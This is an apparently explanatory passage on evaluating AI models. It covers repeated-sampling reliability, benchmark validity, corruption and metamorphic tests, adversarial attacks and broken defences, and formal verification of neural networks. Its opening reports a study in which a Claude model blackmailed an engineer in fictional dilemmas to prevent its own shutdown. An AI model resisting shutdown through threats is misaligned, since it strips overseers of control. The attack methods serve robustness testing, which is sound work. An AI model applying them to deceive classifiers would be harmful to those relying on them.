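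Training on cases that merely resemble the test can also make the test's results misleading. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests that place Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

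On separate automated audits, however, training on test-like cases brought no improvement, even though the original test results alone suggested that the problem was almost solved. The team then tried a much smaller dataset in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. This training achieved the same improvement on the original test but also did better on an audit, a difference that the original test had not shown.

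### Right once or right every time

A tester who asks each question once measures average accuracy, but a language model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this variation on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

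If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the four values in a family gives the probability of getting 16 out of 16 correct.

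The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Astra got all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been spread at random over all its answers, that figure would have been only about 70%, so a few questions accounted for most of its errors. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A single run will reveal the questions a model always gets wrong, but can easily miss intermittent errors. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety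 via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations showed no safety failure in three attempts. That is weak evidence about any one prompt, since a prompt that triggers a failure one time in five will trigger none in three attempts about half the time.

Humanity's First Exam shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. The average may be enough for a tool whose user checks every answer, but an automated process that needs all 16 of its calls to a model to be right requires the stricter measure of consistency. The results do not tell a client how often a model will fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and images caused most of the errors. The results also do not show that people are more consistent than models. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original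 questions right, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer the same question repeatedly.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can be precise, secret and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test's success in measuring what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

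- 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

One example is AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A bank that wanted a model for financial calculations would learn little from AIME scores, even if every question were new to the model.

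The review examined how researchers design and describe benchmarks. It did not show that any particular share of the scores is misleading, and a poorly described benchmark may still be useful. Reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

One way to check validity is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, and should track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of other abilities. If they do not, at least some of the tests are measuring something else. A client with one task can avoid much of this difficulty by testing on examples of the task itself, as most of the Singapore projects did.

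### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Even a good held-out test may fail to distinguish models that will behave very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. On ordinary held-out images, all 50 scored about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

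The authors call this underspecification. Many different models tie for the best performance on the training data and the held-out test, and an arbitrary choice decides which one the developer gets. This is a practical consequence of the Rashomon effect described earlier. If the 50 classifiers had simply learned the same wrong rule from the training data, they should all have failed in much the same way.

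The researchers also found the problem in medical systems. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but markedly different calibration on images from a fifth type that was not in the training data. A clinic using the fifth type might get trustworthy probabilities from one version and misleading ones from the other, and testing on the original four types would not reveal the difference.

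Ten versions of a skin-condition model likewise varied more in their accuracy for particular skin types than in their overall accuracy, though the evidence here is weaker. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain for one skin type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but chance could explain it for another, with only 109 images. The paper describes these results as exploratory.

The team also tested 30 versions of a bigger image classifier, first trained on some 300 million images, and the larger model and extra data did not solve the problem. On average, these versions handled damaged images much better, but their scores still diverged, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. These models are now old, and today's may diverge less on these tests. But a held-out test still cannot show which model is better on a property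 that none of its cases cover.

This is another reason to test the exact model that will be deployed. Developers with several equally accurate models can also use further tests to choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour the application needs, for example by changing the camera, lighting or wording and measuring the effect.

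## Testing robustness by altering the inputs

A robustness test is a controlled experiment. The tester changes one thing about an input, such as the amount of fog in a photograph, and compares the model's outputs on the two versions. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference must come from the fog.

Language models can give different answers to an unchanged question, so testing them also requires a control. Suppose misspelling a question changes a chatbot's answer in 12% of cases, but repeating the original question changes it in 9%. The misspellings then explain only about three percentage points. According to AI Verify Foundation, testers in the Singapore trial measured the robustness of Standard Chartered's email generator by the similarity of drafts produced from the same inputs. That is a useful control, but it does not show what happens when an input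 changes. Resaro did alter the inputs when it tested Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, starting with 100 ordinary queries and introducing faults such as numerical and logical errors.

### Blur, noise and fog

The best-known test of natural damage to images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage:

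- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which occur in low light or through electronic faults.
- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, camera movement and zooming.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 kinds of damage comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these kinds of damage, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs on damage that was not in its training data.

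For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where E is the share of images the model gets wrong at strength s, and each sum runs over the five strengths. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, serves as a yardstick. Dividing by its errors stops a difficult corruption such as fog from counting for more than an easy one such as brightness. The average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

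The later network ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of undamaged images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, a reduction of 45%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7, so the reduction on damaged images was only about 23%. Results on undamaged images alone would therefore have suggested a much larger improvement on damaged ones. The improvement also varied by type of damage. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, but 89% as many when images were blurred as if seen through frosted glass.

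Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies, but they weight all 15 corruptions equally in their score. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing research models. A port buying a camera system should give fog far more weight than zoom blur, and should look at the score for each corruption before the average.

ImageNet-C may also be too harsh a test for some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that it often understates robustness because it assumes the model has no information about the corruption, even after encountering it many times. For example, a model could in principle adapt to fog after processing an hour of foggy camera images.

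A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slowly tilts or brightens. It measures how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. The tester needs no labels because all the frames show the same object.

### Tests that need no right answer

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, applies the same idea to any kind of program. The tester states a relation between inputs and the relation between outputs that must follow from it:

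R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

A program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, and a tester can check this without knowing the square of any number. For a model that judges whether a review is favourable, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relation that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the verdict. Other relations require the verdict to change, for example when the tester adds "not" to a sentence.

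The procedure takes little effort because any existing text can serve as a starting point. A program alters the text, runs the model on both versions and flags each pair that breaks the relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to three language models in 561,267 tests. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a text did not establish whether a man was performing, but answered that a paraphrase of the text did.

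The relation broke in 18% of tests overall, in 21% of those with keyboard mistakes and in 15% of those with simulated scanning errors. The models, which also included Llama 3.1, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the experiment's findings about the method are less dated.

A model can pass these tests by being consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues checked for this using data with known answers. In about 27% of tests the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In a further 11% of tests the original answer was right and the relation failed, often because the altered text had exposed a new error, which a test using only the original questions would have missed.

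The method also raises false alarms. The researchers examined 967 flagged pairs by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a bad alteration. In the question "What is the capital of Chile?", one program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which many people could not read either. In other cases the model gave two acceptable answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II.

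Randomness also explains some failures. When the team ran 99,099 failing pairs nine more times, 28% failed in all ten runs, but almost 40% failed in half the runs or fewer. Cho and colleagues do not consider this a major concern, but a client who wants to know whether misspellings cause errors has good reason to repeat the unaltered question too.

A relation can also be wrong for some inputs. Mirroring a photograph of a pedestrian should not change the label, but mirroring a "turn left" sign should. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes screening each relation before use and allowing verdicts such as "outside the relation's domain" and "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. This helps testers avoid reporting faults in the test as faults in the model.

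### Newly collected test sets

All these alterations are artificial. Another approach is to collect new examples by following the test set's original procedures closely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and then ran existing classifiers on the new images.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain these drops, because the 95% confidence interval for a model that is right about 75% of the time on 10,000 images extends less than one point either side of the measured accuracy.

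The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test as on the old one, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This counts against the explanation that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test sets. If they had, the models with the highest scores should have gained the most from the tuning and lost the most on new images. The authors conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and that the classifiers could not handle even this small difference.

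So the old tests were a good guide to which model was better, but not to how often it would be right. A client choosing between two products may be able to rely on the ranking, but one with a pass mark of 93% cannot assume that a model scoring 95% on the supplier's test will stay above that mark on new data. The ranking is also less reliable when conditions change more. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, classifiers that tied on ordinary images differed widely on pixelated ones.

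### Searching for the worst input

Corruption tests measure average performance on kinds of damage chosen in advance. An adversarial search looks for the most harmful change to one particular input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a maximisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters, which stay fixed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image. The limit ε is the most that any single value in the image may change. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and each value may change by at most 8, which people can barely see.

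The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, even though for this purpose the steps go up the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to move each colour value to make the loss larger.
3. Move every value a small step α in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has gone past the limit back to it.
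5. Repeat from step 2, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and then try again from other starting points.

In symbols, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the operation in step 4. Suppose a red value starts at 100, the step is 2 and the gradient always points upwards. The value climbs to 108 in four rounds. The fifth would take it to 110, so Π returns it to 108.

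Random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack of the same size. A simple model might multiply each of d colour values by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and add up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the right direction can move the total by εwd. Random shifts of size ε mostly cancel out, and typically move it by only εw√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the attack moves the total about 55 times as far. Neural networks are more complicated, but *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also reports that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

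Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. A tester who can only send inputs to the model can estimate the gradient from many queries, which takes longer. The tester can also attack a similar model and try the resulting images on the client's model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even the best of these transferred attacks typically work less than half the time, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness.

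Developers can also use the same search to defend a model. In adversarial training, they attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 model was still 46% accurate under the strongest attack they tried.

### Why claims of robustness fail

Later attacks defeated many other defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 from papers recently accepted at leading conferences, and circumvented all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but those attacks were too weak.

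One defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at one point does not show how the loss changes nearby. The original attacks took only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced the model's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made the model's errors harder to find without removing them, which researchers call gradient masking.

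Another defence added noise to each input and measured how much the model's scores moved, in order to detect attacks. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial images. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because the model's confidence in the images they produce is unusually high or unusually low. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category, and allowed for the added noise. The detector caught none of them. A third defence depended on a step that took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. This changes nothing mathematically, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and an attacker could leave it out.

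These failures share a cause, which is that developers have to search for weaknesses in their own defences, and a poor search gives them a better result. All but one of the teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The researchers picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not mean that every defence fails, but it does mean that before a robustness figure can be relied on, someone trying to lower it has to attack the defence.

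When testers run several attacks, Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the best attack for each image, because a real attacker could use whichever works. Suppose one attack defeats images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another defeats images 31 to 60. The model has 70% accuracy against each attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can use both.

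### The current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies this rule with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also lists the lowest accuracy found with other methods. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit.

| Model | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (published 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
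| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| A k-Winners Take All model | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Model with no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These standings were still current in mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, lists the same leader, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted the same 98 defended models in July, none newer than 2024. The model by Mądry and colleagues scores only about two points below its original claim. MeanSparse would rank first on the fixed attacks alone, but an attack tailored to it moved it to second. RobustBench welcomes such attacks and notes that they cannot, by definition, be standardised.

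The top-ranked model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, even on an easy task with ten categories. With 100 categories, the best model correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.66% of attacked ones, again according to RobustBench.

Defending a model also makes it less accurate on ordinary images. The size of the gap depends on the undefended baseline, and Bunzel uses several. The leader is only about one point behind the undefended model in the table, but it makes almost 13 times as many mistakes as the best undefended classifier, which scores 99.5%. Across all the defended models, the gap averages 12.0 points against the best classifier and 7.6 against undefended models of the same or similar design, so some of it comes from differences in design. The undefended model may be a reasonable choice for a factory that controls its own cameras, but it may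 not be for a company that screens uploaded images for fraud.

All these scores apply to one type of change. A sticker on a road sign is a different type, because it changes a few pixels by much more than 8. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging type. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work at the scale of deployed systems that handle both images and text.

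### What the toolkits do

Testers rarely write these attacks from scratch. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open library that began at IBM, supplies attacks and defences that a tester can connect to a model. Foolbox is another such library, which Tramèr and colleagues used. RobustBench offers AutoAttack and more than 80 defended models, so a developer can compare a new model with existing ones in a few lines of code. The US Defense Department's JATIC programme (Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability) has produced open tools that work together, including one that imitates natural effects on images and one that adapts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for military testers. Commercial test benches, such as Advai's, do a similar job.

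Auto-ART, a tool Talluri released in 2026, offers more than 50 attacks and checks for gradient masking before it starts the ones that need more computation. In Talluri's own evaluation, strong models' worst score across several types of change was 23.5 points below their average. Nobody independent has confirmed that figure yet, but it illustrates why a report should give the worst score as well as the average.

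Maintainers may update older tools less often. In August 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms showed no change to RobustBench's code since 31 March. A toolkit that nobody updates will still run but lack newer attacks. Clients should ask which version the tester used, when its maintainers last added an attack, and how much time the tester spent adapting the attacks to the client's system. Tramèr and colleagues believe this adaptation cannot be automated.

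### How much of the model a test exercises

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. A line that no test has reached could contain any fault. DeepXplore, a testing tool that researchers published in 2017, introduced a similar measure for neural networks, called neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold / all neurons.

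The comparison with lines of code is weak because a programmer writes each line for a purpose, while a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. Two images might together activate every neuron in a small network, giving 100% coverage, but leave almost every combination untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage did not produce better tests. Test sets with higher coverage tended to find fewer faults, and their images tended to be less natural.

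Later measures are more detailed. DeepGauge divides the range of values each neuron took in training into sections, then counts how many sections the tests reach and also tracks values outside the range. Surprise adequacy measures how far the network's internal response to a test input is from its responses to the training data. This measure can help a tester decide which unlabelled images to label first, since an unusual response may indicate an unfamiliar case. But neither measure can show that a client has tested enough, because a harmful input may produce an ordinary response, as the inputs in the attack on the noise-based detector did.

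Coverage of the operating conditions is easier for a buyer to interpret than a figure such as 85% neuron coverage, because it identifies gaps that someone can fill, such as a lack of tests on wet roads at night.

### What a failed search proves

An error found by a search is real if the original label is still correct for the altered input. A failed search shows only that this method found no error with the computing and limits used. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy, and better attacks can only lower that bound.

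The formula for failure-free cases assumes a random sample of the cases the system will encounter. The steps of an adversarial search are not a random sample, so the formula cannot convert a thousand steps that find no failure into a failure rate.

Testers can still check whether a search was adequate. Adding steps and starting points should eventually stop improving the attack, and loosening the limit should make it succeed more often. In one of the 13 cases that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the original attacks could not reduce a digit classifier's accuracy to zero even when they could change each pixel by half the brightness range. Changes that large can turn every image the same uniform grey, so the attacks were inadequate and their failure was no evidence that the classifier was strong.

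Passing these checks makes a failed search more convincing, but not conclusive. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, and the final losses were close together. They acknowledge that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could still exist. Ruling those out, even within a fixed distance of a single image, requires a mathematical proof.

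## Proving properties of a neural network

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because even a narrow range of inputs contains far too many combinations to try. For a network f, a set of inputs D and a condition P, the claim to prove is

f(x) satisfies P for every x in D.

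For an image classifier, D is often every image within a fixed distance of one photograph, and P is that the label stays the same. An adversarial search can disprove this claim by finding one image that gets a different label, but only a proof can establish it. For an aircraft controller, D might be every situation in which another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead, and P might be that the network does not recommend staying on course.

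### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small one is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and the requirement is that y is always above 0.1.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y must lie between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This does not prove the requirement, because 0 is below 0.1. The range is too wide because y could reach 0 only if x₁ were 0.4 in the sum and 0.6 in the difference at the same time.

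A better method keeps the formulas and works out the range at the end. Here y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the requirement holds.

Now let x₁ go as low as 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ then runs from −0.2 to 0.5, so the second ReLU sometimes passes its input on and sometimes outputs zero. Verifiers handle this by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines, which is called linear relaxation. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

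αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example the upper line is 5(z + 0.2)/7. Putting it in place of the second ReLU gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 5(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/7 = (2x₁ + 12x₂ − 1)/7.

The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.1, where it is about 0.057. This is much better than the −0.3 that simple ranges would have given, but still below 0.1.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.2. The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every allowed input.

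Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs that could each be either active or inactive would have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound is practical only when the bounds settle most branches early.

### How a modern verifier tightens its bounds

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The α and β in its name are two sets of numbers that it adjusts to improve the bounds.

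The slope of the lower line is α. In the example, y is at most x₁ + x₂ − α(x₁ − x₂). This gives an upper limit of 0.9 when α = 0, but when α = 1 it simplifies to 2x₂, which is at most 0.6, the true maximum of y. In a large network, the tool searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

The β term tightens the limits by using the condition that a split imposes. In the branch where x₁ is less than x₂, the ranges alone allow y = x₁ + x₂ to reach 0.9. But x₂ − x₁ is positive throughout this branch, so adding β(x₂ − x₁) to the upper limit keeps it valid. With β = 1 the limit becomes 2x₂, which is again at most 0.6. These calculations suit graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once.

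A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Simple ranges are sound but incomplete, since they could not prove that y stays above 0.1. An adversarial search that returned "true" whenever it found no counterexample would be complete but unsound. Branch-and-bound can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time. In practice testers set a time limit, and a run that times out neither proves nor disproves the property.

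### The aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied formal proof to neural networks built for serious use. Their solver, described in *Reluplex* (2017), extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, then corrects them, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) adds that the solver can often disregard many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty. Katz and others later built a successor, Marabou, which also splits ReLUs into cases.

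The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each network scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties was that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

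Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Because the networks were a prototype, the counterexamples are not evidence of faults in an aircraft in service, but they show that a verifier can be as useful for finding faults as for ruling them out.

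### What the competitions show

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered that year and seven finished. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer participants had voted to include. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

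α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2025 it solved 2,575 regular problems, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 out of 3,373, or 94%. These were 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
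| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A client should not expect a verifier to settle 94% of the client's own problems. The participants choose the regular benchmarks, and benchmark designers naturally prefer problems that verifiers can solve. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, solved 46% using only an adversarial search and bounds without branching. But some designers removed the easy problems from their benchmarks, which lowers the scores.

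The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92% without a wrong answer. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, so specialised verifiers may now take much less time to write. Users still have to establish that a verifier is sound.

The competition's organisers give ten points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Even so, they counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in 2026. Agate, a new tool, had 955 of them, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

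In 2025 the number of wrong answers depended on rounding, because some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another. When the organisers required an exact violation on their own machines, they counted 62 wrong answers. The count rose to 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because more counterexamples were then valid and more claimed proofs were therefore wrong. Of these, 437 came from SobolBox, whose developer acknowledges that its "true" answers are unsound. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software used for checking and ruled that a counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof if it depends on a tolerance.

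Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "true" answer is much harder to check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but an unsound tool could also have got full marks, because the designers had removed nearly every problem for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a client could ask for results from two unrelated verifiers, and for their scores on problems with known answers.

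### How far the methods reach

The result for VGG-16 shows that proofs can succeed even for a large network. The difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive within the chosen set of inputs, and a very small set may leave few of them undecided. One benchmark in the competition uses a network rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the proof harder.

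The architectures used in today's large models are harder to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The winner left more than a third of the problems unsolved even for these small networks, with each colour value changing by at most 1/255.

The sentence benchmark shows how researchers work around the problem for language. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists of numbers. The verifier then checked whether the small network gave every point in the box the right label, and the check failed for 61% of the boxes.

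These proofs and failures apply only to the small network. A bad point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Still, a small verified classifier could screen the inputs to a large model that nobody can verify.

Work on networks that process long sequences is also at an early stage. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026) reports guarantees for two-layer models with 64 units per layer and no pretraining. None of this work is close to proving a property of a current chatbot.

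### Randomised smoothing

One method gives guarantees for larger image classifiers because it ignores their internal workings. In randomised smoothing, a tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let p, which must be above one half, be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Then no change to the image smaller than

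R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The formula holds because changing the image by a distance r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the top label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

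The tester estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. By the formula given earlier for failure-free cases, if 688 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. If a tester certified 10,000 images this way, up to about ten of the certificates could be false.

Larger guarantees take far more computation. Doubling the radius to 2.33 with the same noise would take about 4.2 million copies that all get the same label. Even at the smaller radius, certifying every frame from a camera that takes 30 a second would require more than 20,000 classifications a second.

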